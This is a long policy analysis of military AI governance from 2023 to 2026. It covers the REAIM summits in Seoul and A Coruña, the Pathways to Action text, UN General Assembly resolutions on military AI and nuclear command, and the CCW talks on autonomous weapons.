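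Analysts have offered two main explanations for China's decision not to endorse the text. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that some observers suspected a military motive. In their view, American restrictions on advanced chips had already slowed China down, and Beijing did not want to endorse a framework that could slow it further. The foundation also suggests that China prefers UN-led rules to agreements it sees as Western. At the ministerial meeting, China pointed to its own Global Initiative for AI Governance of October 2023. It had also sponsored a resolution on AI capacity-building that the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024.

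The military explanation is plausible as a general motive but does not explain much about why China did not endorse this text. The Blueprint was not binding and did not restrict research, and the United States endorsed it despite facing the same military competition. China's preference for the UN is better documented, since its ambassador had argued in The Hague that the UN should be the main channel. But China endorsed the Call to Action anyway, so this preference cannot be the whole explanation. The Blueprint may have been specific enough that endorsing it felt like accepting other countries' rules. If Boulanin is right that the Hague organisers counted states as endorsing unless they opted out, and Seoul required a clearer statement of support, some of the change could also be procedural.

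Several headlines tied the refusal to the nuclear clause. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* linked it to an earlier White House account of China's reluctance to commit to limits. Two months after Seoul, however, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China is therefore unlikely to have rejected the principle of human control. It may have disliked the Seoul wording, which three Western nuclear powers had written and which is broader than Lima's. Point 5 covers the information before the decision and the actions after it, as well as the decision itself.

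### Other governments that stayed out

China was one of roughly 30 countries that sent a government representative but did not back the Blueprint, according to Lee. India and Israel were two others, and both had also declined to endorse the Call to Action. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada gives no reason for either decision. Israel may have objected to the principles in point 9, which include reliability, explanation and tracing. It had tried to remove similar terms from a draft report in Geneva the year before.

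Support was also thin in Southeast Asia. RSIS found that only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the text by January 2025, even though Singapore had hosted the Asian consultation and co-hosted the summit. Some governments that did not endorse it may have wanted a treaty, preferred the UN, or feared restrictions on their fight against armed groups. Governments expressed all three views in the consultations, but Afina rarely says which governments held them, so it is hard to tell which view explains a particular refusal.

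Brekelmans told Lee that it was unrealistic to expect every country to join. He called the question of how to deal with those that did not comply "a complicated dilemma".

### No money for implementation

RSIS thought the Blueprint would achieve little unless countries committed resources to it. Point 16 comes closest to such a commitment because countries agree in it to cooperate on capacity-building, but no government had to provide money or staff. This mattered because governments started from very different positions. According to Afina, some had teams working only on AI, while in many armed forces the same staff covered every emerging technology.

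RSIS suggested that each of the five hosts lead a working group on one subject, that endorsing countries fund a wider role for the Global Commission in implementation, and that the regional consultations become permanent. It expected many governments to find regional projects easier to fund than a global body over which they had less influence.

Closing the summit for the hosts, Cho called the Blueprint "our foundation" and said the next task was to turn its principles into concrete actions. Cho also looked forward to the Global Commission's recommendations the following year, but announced no budget or timetable for carrying out the Blueprint.

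South Korean officials told Lee they would raise the Blueprint at the UN General Assembly that October. Kenya's defence minister, Soipan Tuya, said Kenya would lead the first UN resolution on responsible military AI with the Netherlands and South Korea, according to Daum. The General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution in November.

Officials were still discussing the place and date of the next summit when the Seoul summit ended, and four months later they had announced neither. But Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held five more regional consultations with France, Kenya and Pakistan before the A Coruña summit, according to UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026).

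## A Coruña, February 2026: a practical text that neither the United States nor China endorsed

The organisers planned the third REAIM summit for September 2025 but postponed it to February 2026, according to Bruun and colleagues. The reason is unclear. RSIS called the delay "inadvertent" and thought that governments had lost some momentum. Nearly 17 months passed between Seoul and A Coruña, compared with nearly 19 between The Hague and Seoul, so the length of the gap alone doesn't support this view. But more changed during the second gap, including the government of the United States.

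The delay gave the drafters time to use the report of the Global Commission, the expert body that Hoekstra had announced in The Hague. The Commission published it on 24 September 2025, according to *Responsible by Design* (UNODA, 2025), the UN disarmament office's account of an event about the report. The summit was originally scheduled for the same month.

### The Global Commission's report

The report is GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025). Byung-se Yun chaired the Commission, whose 17 other members included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, and Michael Horowitz, who heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Another 31 experts advised the Commission, including several who had assessed the earlier summits, such as Afina, Boulanin and Dorsey.

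The commissioners took sole responsibility for the content, but ministries in the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Britain, Kenya and Singapore sent them comments as they wrote. All six governments had hosted or co-hosted a REAIM summit or were about to. The proposals are unlikely to have surprised the officials who prepared the text for A Coruña.

The report's main idea is "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage. Before ordering the program that ranks buildings as targets, an army might decide that the program must show the evidence behind each ranking and check every site against a list of schools and hospitals. Adding those features after delivery would be harder, and the army might find no way to explain the program's rankings.

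The report has three guiding principles. In RSIS's summary, international law applies to military AI, armed forces should follow structured processes for design, development and testing across a system's whole life, and the people who develop and use AI need support to exercise informed judgement. The five core recommendations are more specific:

- Anchor the development and use of military AI in ethical principles and international law.
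- Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.
- Conclude a legally binding agreement that keeps humans in control of decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
- Establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue.
- Develop a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help countries build capacity.

The Commission's nuclear recommendation is firmer than the Seoul clause, because it calls for a treaty rather than a non-binding invitation, but it is also narrower. As UNODA quotes it, the treaty would cover only "the decision to authorize the use of nuclear weapons". The Seoul clause also covers critical actions that inform the decision or carry it out. If warning software wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision that the treaty covers.

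The report seems to go further elsewhere. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, told the event in October 2025 that the report's red lines included keeping AI out of nuclear decision-making and prohibiting AI from selecting and engaging targets autonomously. Horowitz told the same audience that the report had practical recommendations that all states should be able to support.

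### Two days in A Coruña

The summit took place on 4 and 5 February 2026 and was smaller than the first two, which each drew close to 2,000 people. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) reported more than 1,500 registrations, while *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine Revista Española de Defensa, put participation at over 1,000.

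Reuters' commonly cited figure of 85 countries attending may be slightly too high. Revista Española de Defensa wrote of "some 85 delegations", and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs of more than 80 delegations from countries and international organisations, so a few of the 85 may not have been states. The 35 endorsements are 41 per cent of 85 countries, or 44 per cent of 80, both well above the "around a third" in the press reports.

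Spanish commanders said that AI was necessary but needed limits. On the opening day, Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, the chief of the defence staff, said armed forces needed AI to achieve superiority in combat and make up for a shortage of personnel. He also called keeping a "human in the loop" a non-negotiable legal and moral requirement for Spain's forces. On the second day, senior officers from the army, navy and air force agreed that AI should help people make decisions but that nobody should treat its recommendations as binding orders.

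### Did a storm keep the Spanish ministers away?

A storm kept two Spanish ministers from the summit, and reports that it also kept a third away are partly accurate. José Manuel Albares, the foreign minister, was due to speak at the closing session. The Diplomat in Spain's *Storm prevents Albares from participating in the world summit* (2026) reports that the plane carrying him and Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, turned back to Madrid because of the weather. Alberto Ucelay, a senior foreign ministry official, closed the summit instead.

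Margarita Robles, the defence minister, missed only the opening. Bad weather forced her plane to land in Santiago de Compostela the day before, but she reached the summit later, spoke to journalists and met the defence ministers of Bolivia, Cape Verde, Kenya, North Macedonia and Mauritania. Revista Española de Defensa confirms this account.

Because of the storm, Spain probably lost some attention and a chance to persuade undecided colleagues at the last session. South Korea's foreign minister had closed the Seoul summit in person. But neither account reports that the weather kept foreign delegations away, and governments could still endorse the text afterwards, as ten did by July. Meeting Robles did not guarantee support either. Of the five countries whose ministers did so, only Kenya appears on the July list of the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

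### What delegates said about declining

Neither the United States nor China seems to have publicly explained why it did not endorse the Pathways. The Reuters report from the closing day quotes no delegate from either country. Reuters attributed the low support partly to tension between the United States and its European allies. Several unnamed attendees and delegates said this tension had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The report doesn't identify those countries, so it is unclear whether the delegates were describing their own governments or guessing about others.

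Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In game theory, this is a situation in which two players would both do better if both held back, but each gains by not holding back, whatever the other does. A country that restrained its military AI alone could fall behind a rival, so neither restrains itself and both end up less safe. Brekelmans thought that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. The Netherlands, which faces the same dilemma, endorsed the text.

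Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, said more specifically that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though the document was non-binding. Afina had attended the regional consultations before Seoul, so this remark carries more weight than the anonymous ones, but it doesn't identify any government or policy.

Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published just before the summit, predicted that the United States would not actively drive the discussions. It pointed to the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and sets "any lawful use" as the limit on how the armed forces may use AI. The administration had also voted against a UN resolution on military AI in autumn 2025. All this makes it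 unsurprising that the United States did not endorse the A Coruña text, but none of it is about that text.

There is less evidence about China's reasons. Just Security reported that China had objected to the Seoul text mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions. The A Coruña text has no such language, but China still did not endorse it. Either the nuclear clause was never the main obstacle, or China had another reason by 2026.

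As RSIS points out, the Pathways to Action is the first REAIM text without the support of either the United States or China. China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, contrary to a Reuters report that it had stayed out of the texts from both earlier summits.

### "20 principles" or 28 paragraphs

The REAIM Pathways to Action has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first seven are introductory, and paragraph 7 ends by inviting "all stakeholders, as applicable" to do the 21 things listed in paragraphs 8 to 28. Reuters wrongly described the document as a commitment to 20 principles, and Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026), a trade press article, wrongly called it a "20-point declaration". Reporters may have worked from an earlier draft or confused the document with the Seoul Blueprint, which does have 20 points.

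The word "principles" also poorly describes most of the 21 items, which include keeping records and training staff. Paragraph 7 explains this practical emphasis by stating that it is time for steps towards "operationalization" of the principles in the first two texts, which means turning them into procedures. According to Just Security, the organisers had recognised that the Blueprint offered little guidance on how to carry out its points.

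Paragraph 3 of the introduction also mentions the UN resolutions on military AI, the secretary-general's report and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. It omits the US-led Political Declaration, which the Blueprint had listed, but this may not be significant because the paragraph covers only developments since Seoul. In paragraph 4 the endorsers "take note" of the Global Commission's report and its recommendations, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without agreeing to it.

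### Law and accountability: paragraphs 8 to 12

Paragraph 8 calls for compliance with applicable international law, which every state is already obliged to follow. Paragraph 9 adopts the Commission's main idea and calls on governments and companies to build responsible use into a system from initial planning to retirement.

Paragraph 10 goes further on accountability than the earlier texts. States as well as individuals should remain accountable, for omissions as well as actions, and governments should avoid "accountability gaps". Such a gap could easily arise after a mistaken strike on a school. The officer who approved the target blames the program's ranking of targets, the company replies that the program met its specification, and the general who bought it points out that the officer made the final decision. Under paragraph 10, the state would still be accountable for the strike. A commander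 who knew that the program made such mistakes and did nothing might also be accountable, because the paragraph covers omissions.

Paragraph 11 lists technical problems, including unreliable systems, unintended biases and outputs that nobody can explain or trace. Its remedy is AI assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system is reliable and secure enough for its job. It also calls for governments to prepare for AI that improves faster than the methods for checking it, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at them.

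Neither term appears in either earlier REAIM text. The first plenary session in the summit programme from REAIM (2026) was about AGI, AI agents and human control, and the Commission's chair had also written that races towards AGI and superintelligence were "well underway". Still, the paragraph's only request is that governments recognise and anticipate the problem. A defence ministry could buy a system its testers could no longer assess without clearly contradicting the paragraph, because the text contains no advice to wait for adequate tests.

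Paragraph 12 states that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right degree of human involvement depends on factors including the operational context, the system's capabilities, and its users' training and fatigue. This helps with the case of the officer who has ninety seconds to approve a target. An exhausted officer with no training on the program exercises very little judgement, and a critic could now cite the text to argue that the headquarters should slow down or assign more people. A commander could also cite it to defend the ninety-second limit, because "operational context" may include an enemy who will move the ammunition in two minutes.

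The Pathways also never mention human control. Point 9 of the REAIM Blueprint called for measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", but the Pathways mention human judgement only in a paragraph about decision support. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the press on the closing day that Spain had stressed human responsibility and control "at all times", especially in decisions such as the use of force. The Spanish government evidently held a firmer position than the one in the document it presented.

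### National measures: paragraphs 13 to 21

These nine paragraphs are the most practical part of any REAIM text. They follow a system roughly from development to the investigation of mistakes.

Paragraph 13 calls on armed forces to involve the relevant personnel in development and testing, to train commanders, and to give operators a structured period of training before they use a system on operations. Paragraph 14 suggests assessing risks before deployment and updating the assessments as the system or the threat changes. It also mentions emergent behaviours, which a system's developers neither planned nor predicted.

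Paragraph 15 recommends writing test requirements into procurement, so that a company knows before bidding what its product must pass. It also recommends tying each system to the specific uses for which the armed forces have tested it. For example, an army that had tested the target-ranking program on images of open desert would record that limit and test the program again before using it in a city, where an ammunition store and a school may look much the same from above. The text sets no pass mark and recommends only that requirements be proportionate to the benefits and risks.

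Paragraph 16 calls for states to conduct legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare that use AI. This is stronger than the Seoul wording, in which states only encouraged the development of review procedures. But the reviews need only be "consistent with applicable international legal obligations", so a government that has not joined Additional Protocol I could argue that it has no such obligation. The paragraph also leaves open whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare.

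Paragraph 17 covers attacks on data, including poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data a system learns from. For example, an armed group that knew an army was training software on local images might park lorries outside empty buildings for weeks, so that the software learned to associate lorries with the wrong sites.

Paragraph 18 asks for audit trails and documentation throughout a system's life, and for ways to report incidents. After the strike on the school, an audit trail could show which images the program used, which version of the software was running, how it ranked the sites and how long the officer looked at the screen. Investigators could use it to tell whether the cause was bad data, a software fault or a hurried approval. Without these records, much of paragraph 10 would be hard to apply, because nobody could establish who did what. The text does not ask armed forces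 to show the records to outsiders, so an embarrassed government could keep them secret.

Paragraph 19 applies accountability to doctrine, rules of engagement and the design of the screen. An officer is more likely to spot a mistake if the screen shows the evidence both for and against a target than if it shows only a ranking and an approve button. Paragraph 20 encourages clear chains of command and suggests digital forensics and reviews after operations.

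Finally, paragraph 21 encourages each state to appoint a national contact, "for example, a Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent", to coordinate work across government and with other countries. This would be cheap, and outsiders could easily check whether a government had done it. But the text gives the officer no powers, and an official who could only circulate advice would matter less than one who could stop a purchase after a failed test.

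The strength of the requests varies by paragraph. States should "conduct" legal reviews and "maintain" audit trails, but only "consider" risk assessments, "promote" testing and "encourage" the appointment of a responsible officer. It is odd that the text is firmer about keeping records than about assessing risks before deployment, because records mostly help after something has gone wrong.

Many of these measures were not new to NATO members. López Calderón described the alliance's principles, including explainability, traceability and reliability, as mandatory for any AI system within NATO. An ally that already followed them would have had to change little to endorse the Pathways. A country with no policy on military AI would have had much more to do, although it could have used the text instead of drawing up its own checklist.

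### Confidence-building and capacity: paragraphs 22 to 24

Paragraph 23 of the REAIM Pathways gives examples of confidence-building measures, which the Blueprint had mentioned without giving any. States could exchange information about their policies, oversight and methods of legal review, hold joint seminars and table-top exercises (in which officials talk through an imagined crisis), and visit each other's facilities. They could also set up ways to communicate in a crisis.

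The last of these could prevent a war. If a software fault sent one country's drones across a disputed border, the neighbour would have to decide within minutes whether an attack had begun. If the two defence ministries had already agreed whom to call and what to report, the first country could explain the fault before its neighbour fired.

These measures are voluntary, but the bigger weakness is that few pairs of rivals, for whom they are most useful, endorsed the text. The July list of the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes South Korea but not North Korea, Ukraine but not Russia, Pakistan but not India, and Armenia but not Azerbaijan. Greece and Turkey are both on it and might find paragraph 23 useful.

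Paragraph 22 calls for a shared understanding of what AI does in different military applications. Paragraph 24 promotes capacity-building through regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs, directories of contacts and technical cooperation. It recognises that countries start from unequal positions, as many governments had said in the consultations before Seoul. Like the Blueprint, it commits no money.

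### Industry: paragraphs 25 to 28

The last four paragraphs cover companies and universities and are vaguer than the national measures. Paragraph 25 supports joint research, including on interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its outputs) and robustness (keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions). Paragraph 26 asks endorsers to raise awareness of all three REAIM texts among their industries. Paragraph 27 invites companies to deal early with problems in how people and machines interact, and paragraph 28 calls on future hosts to strengthen links with industry.

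Companies therefore receive invitations and information, but few specific requests. The Pathways don't repeat the 2023 appeal for companies to share their policies on responsible use. Paragraph 15 would be more useful to a government that wanted to influence its suppliers, because payment depends on meeting the test requirements in a contract. Navantia, a Spanish state-owned shipbuilder, exhibited AI products at the summit, and nothing in these four paragraphs would clearly have required it to change any of them.

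### How much of the Commission's advice survived

Writing for RSIS three weeks after the summit, Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu compared the Pathways with the Commission's report. They found that the Pathways broadly reflected the report's three guiding principles but only two of its five core recommendations, those on law and ethics and on national policies for human responsibility. The Pathways left out the proposals for a nuclear treaty, a permanent dialogue and an expert network.

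Harjani and Liu's count is right if a recommendation has to appear in recognisable form, but both recommendations were weakened. As they say, paragraphs 8 to 10 cover the first recommendation, though mainly its legal half. The text refers to "ethical responsibility" but sets out no ethical principles. For the second, they cite paragraphs 12, 15, 19, 20 and 21. Paragraph 10 would be a better match than paragraph 15, which is about testing. More importantly, the Commission wanted policies that guarantee human responsibility, while paragraphs 20 and 21 only encourage governments to take steps towards it.

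The expert network is harder to classify than the count suggests, because paragraph 24 proposes regional centres, knowledge hubs and contact directories, which could do part of the same job. A small country that wanted help with its first legal review could look up a specialist in a directory, but it would still depend on some government to compile the directory. A central network would have had staff for that. Harjani and Liu think states were wary of paying for new multilateral bodies, which would explain why the text proposes smaller, more dispersed arrangements.

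Cost may also explain why the Pathways lack a dialogue mechanism, but governments had another reason to leave it out. UNODA notes that the UN secretary-general had recommended something similar, and the Netherlands and South Korea were already sponsoring talks at the UN. States could have wanted a permanent dialogue but preferred to hold it at the UN, so its absence from the Pathways is weak evidence that they had rejected the idea.

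The lack of a call for a nuclear treaty is the easiest omission to explain. Harjani and Liu argue that nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals. They cite a 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, which no nuclear-armed state voted for, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* also found. A text meant to win British and French support was unlikely to call for such a treaty.

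That argument doesn't explain why the softer Seoul clause disappeared as well. The word "nuclear" does not appear in the Pathways. Yet Britain, France and Pakistan, which endorsed the Pathways in 2026, had already accepted the clause in a non-binding statement in 2024. The United States had endorsed it too, and its 2022 nuclear policy review contained similar wording, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The drafters may have removed the clause to win over China or a new American government, or because the UN had taken up the subject. There is no public record of their reasons. Neither country endorsed the Pathways, so if the drafters removed the clause to win either of them over, it didn't work.

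The omission does not cancel what governments accepted in Seoul. Paragraph 7 builds on the earlier texts, and paragraph 26 contains a request that governments promote them. But a country that joined only in 2026 has not endorsed any REAIM statement about nuclear weapons. The 2026 text also includes neither of the Commission's red lines that Nakamitsu mentioned in October.

### Does the 2026 text ask more than the 2024 one?

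The table compares the three texts on five matters, with the relevant points or paragraphs in brackets.

| Matter | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Endorsers will "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions (6) | Humans remain responsible and can never transfer this to machines (9) | States and individuals remain accountable for actions and omissions; states should avoid accountability gaps (10) and encourage clear chains of command (20) |
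| Nuclear weapons | No provision | Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use (5) | No provision |
| Testing | Warns that adoption without enough testing may cause harm (8) | Commits endorsers to discuss measures such as testing protocols and accreditation (10) | Promotes testing, adds it to procurement and ties systems to the uses for which they passed tests (15) |
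| Legal review | No provision | Encourages the development of effective review procedures (11) | Asks states to conduct reviews, in line with existing obligations (16), and to share their methods (23) |
| Follow-up | Commits endorsers to continue the global dialogue (17) | Commits endorsers to continue global and regional dialogue (20) | Calls on future hosts to strengthen links with industry (28) |

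The 2026 text sets out more for a defence ministry to do in its daily work than the Blueprint, which gave officials a list of subjects to discuss. An official could use the Pathways to draft test requirements for contracts, set up an incident log, train operators before deployment and propose a responsible AI officer. The text only invites states to take these steps, but its detail supports Afina's point that some governments found it uncomfortably concrete.

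The A Coruña text sets fewer limits on military AI than the Seoul Blueprint. It dropped the nuclear clause, the reference to human control over the use of force, the warning about an arms race, and the call to keep harmful military AI away from irresponsible actors. It also has no equivalent of the Blueprint's list of high-impact uses that deserve particular attention. States would therefore have found fewer limits on their conduct to object to than in Seoul, but more paperwork and more records that might later embarrass them.

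The text is also weaker on follow-up. In 2023 and 2024 the endorsers committed to continuing the dialogue. In 2026 they called on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to build on their work, but named no host or date. According to RSIS, the summit ended with no indication of another in 2027. At the closing session, Ucelay asked instead that the summit's conclusions feed into the open debates at the United Nations.

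## The UN votes on military AI, 2024 to 2026

The UN debates that Ucelay mentioned began in 2024, when the Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the General Assembly soon after the Seoul summit. All 193 member states can vote there, including Russia, which was not invited to The Hague or Seoul. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security and includes all member states, votes on a draft before the Assembly takes the final vote. The two results usually differ by only a few votes.

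### The first resolution and the secretary-general's report

The Assembly adopted the first Dutch-Korean text, resolution 79/239, on 24 December 2024. The United States voted for it (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Russia voted against it and Belarus abstained, as their delegates recalled a year later, according to an automatic transcript of the debate (UN Transcripts, 2025, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*).

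The main practical result was a report that the Assembly requested from the secretary-general, António Guterres. He was asked to collect governments' views on military AI and catalogue the rules and principles that states had already proposed, focusing on uses other than autonomous weapons, which the Geneva talks already covered. The UN's disarmament office wrote to every government on 12 February 2025, requesting replies by 11 April. The report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (United Nations, 2025), came out in June and runs to 151 pages, most of them governments' replies.

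Only 31 member states and the European Union replied by the deadline. They included China, India, Israel and Russia, none of which had endorsed the Seoul text, but not the United States. Organisations could also reply, and the annexes include submissions from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a dozen civil society bodies (the UN put the Global Commission in this group) and one company, Microsoft. Only about one government in six replied, probably because many had no settled position yet. The Dutch delegate suggested as much that autumn, telling the First Committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing their national approaches.

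The summary attributes most views to "several States" without naming them, so it is better evidence of which arguments governments made than of which governments made them. Governments called speed one of AI's chief advantages, but they also worried that it would shorten the time for decisions. Both points apply to the officer with ninety seconds to approve a target, because the program may find the ammunition store before the enemy empties it, but the officer has no time to check. Some governments expected AI to help commanders tell civilians from fighters, and some feared that it would lead to indiscriminate force.

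Governments asked for an approach that was "flexible, balanced, realistic and incremental", and the first three adjectives also appear in point 18 of the REAIM Blueprint. The overlap may only reflect the organisers repeating their own text, because the Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore, Spain and the United Kingdom were all among the 31.

### Resolution 80/58

The Netherlands and South Korea returned to the First Committee in autumn 2025 with an updated text, which mainly added a plan for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. According to UN Transcripts, the Dutch delegate described this as a "gradual step by step approach" and said the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint. A government could therefore vote for the text whether it hoped for a treaty or wanted to prevent one.

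The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025, with 167 votes in favour, 5 against and 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

China is not listed among the opponents or abstainers. The same account lists it as abstaining on a resolution about autonomous weapons that day, so it was taking part in the votes and almost certainly voted for 80/58. About two months later, at the A Coruña summit, it endorsed no document. India, which had also declined the texts of the first two summits, is not listed as opposing or abstaining either, and it explained its vote to the committee.

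Member states can also ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, which reveal more than the overall count. Russia's delegate complained that two paragraphs promoted "non inclusive regional formats", above all the REAIM summit, and said Russia would abstain on both. The Assembly kept one by 148 votes to none with 10 abstentions, and the other by 151 to none with 7, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). No state, not even the United States, voted against a favourable mention of REAIM, but approving a mention of a summit falls far short of endorsing the documents it produces.

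Russia objected more broadly that the draft promoted an "exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use. Its delegate argued that criteria such as "human centered, reliable and trustworthy" do not exist in international humanitarian law. Russia and Israel had made a similar argument in Geneva in 2023. Russia also thought the text exaggerated the risks, arguing that AI in weapons could reduce errors, and it opposed a role for companies, academics and civil society.

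The complaint about vocabulary has some basis, because at the regional consultations before the Seoul summit Afina found no consensus on what "responsible" means. But "exclusively Western" is a poor description of a text that South Korea co-wrote and 167 states supported.

Iran's delegate objected that states still understood too little about military AI to claim that existing international law fully applied to it, and said that nobody should monopolise the technology. Belarus complained that the text did not define its key concepts, and it preferred to use existing forums, including the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

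### Why the United States changed its vote

Between the two votes, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as US president. The United States told the committee that his administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It said the resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American soldiers. It also argued that UN decisions about the direction of AI would hold back innovation and seriously infringe the sovereignty of states.

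In the central paragraph of Resolution 80/58, quoted by UNODA, the Assembly decides to hold the exchanges and asks for a "written factual summary" of them. The resolution gives the UN no control. The United States based its argument on where such meetings might eventually lead. Any state that fears a treaty could make the same argument, but most such states evidently judged the risk small.

The United States does not seem to have objected to the idea of responsible use. Russia and Iran both announced that they would vote against the paragraphs containing that idea. Russia identified two such paragraphs, and each received two votes against. If those votes came from Russia and Iran, the United States opposed neither paragraph. That would fit the claim in its statement that it was the first to adopt ethical principles for military AI.

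The United States also objects to the UN's role in AI outside the military. In February 2026 the Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on the impacts and risks of AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). That vote supports the US delegation's explanation that it opposed the military AI resolution over sovereignty. Klare connects the vote on military AI to Trump's call for the United States to win a race for "global dominance" in the technology, which may well be the deeper motive.

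### The resolution on AI in nuclear command

On the same day, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI and nuclear weapons. It concerns command, control and communications systems, the networks that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution received 49 fewer votes in favour than resolution 80/58.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using the weapons. Under such a policy, software could still warn a president that missiles were probably incoming, but it could not start the process of firing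 back.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, India and Pakistan very probably abstained, since the United Nations does not list them among the opponents and all three explained their positions in the committee. The other votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

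Britain and France voted against a text whose preamble cited their own promise of human control, which they had made in 2022 and accepted again in Seoul. Other governments were now demanding human control from them and asking for published proof. The vote is therefore weak evidence that Britain and France want to give machines a larger role. It fits better with Harjani and Liu's point about nuclear-armed states resisting outside conditions.

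Separate votes showed that the unease went beyond the demand. One paragraph of the preamble warns that AI can malfunction, hallucinate (produce confident but false output) and reflect biases in its data, which could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. Few engineers would dispute this, yet Reaching Critical Will recorded 7 votes against the paragraph and 47 abstentions. Even the decision to put the subject on the agenda for 2026 drew 8 votes against and 44 abstentions. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, described the resolution as a cautious move towards reducing risk and attributed its limits partly to the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

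### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls them the first gathering of their kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend, but the examples that experts discussed included its Maven Smart System, which US forces had used earlier in the year to help identify targets for airstrikes in Iran. The experts also discussed software that recommends courses of action to commanders.

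The meeting dealt directly with decision support. Many participants said that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement and make errors more likely to cause harm. They feared unintended escalation as well as civilian deaths. Some raised nuclear command, and many participants stressed that people, not machines, must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

They agreed much less on what to do. From strictest to weakest, the proposals included a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. The ban would prevent an army from using the program that ranks buildings as targets, while an exchange of information would only require it to tell other governments something about how it used the program. Russia's representative was, in Klare's words, "adamantly opposed to any binding measures".

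The meeting reached no consensus on a response, but participants largely agreed that further consultations would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly might do next. Russia had predicted the previous autumn that delegates would only repeat well-known positions. That seems to be roughly what happened on binding rules, partly because of Russia.

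### Autonomous weapons: two more years of talks

The mandate of the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons ran out in 2026, so governments had to decide how to continue. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement in which 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiating an instrument. Bruun and colleagues report that other states saw no need for one because they considered existing law sufficient. They also point out that governments could take the subject to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, or outside the UN, as they had done with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

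The talks produced an agreed text in early September 2026. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

A CCW review conference followed in November. After five days of talks that ended early on 21 November, the convention's 128 member countries agreed to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, the conference president, Julien Thoni, says that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), American and Russian opposition weakened the agreement, which leaves open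 whether the instrument will be legally binding.

This is a small step forward because the new mandate is to draft the instrument itself, while the old one was to formulate "elements of an instrument". Thoni expected the process to determine which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states can only regulate. But the new mandate, like the old one, leaves the legal status open, so the central disagreement has not changed since 2023. Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch both expressed disappointment.

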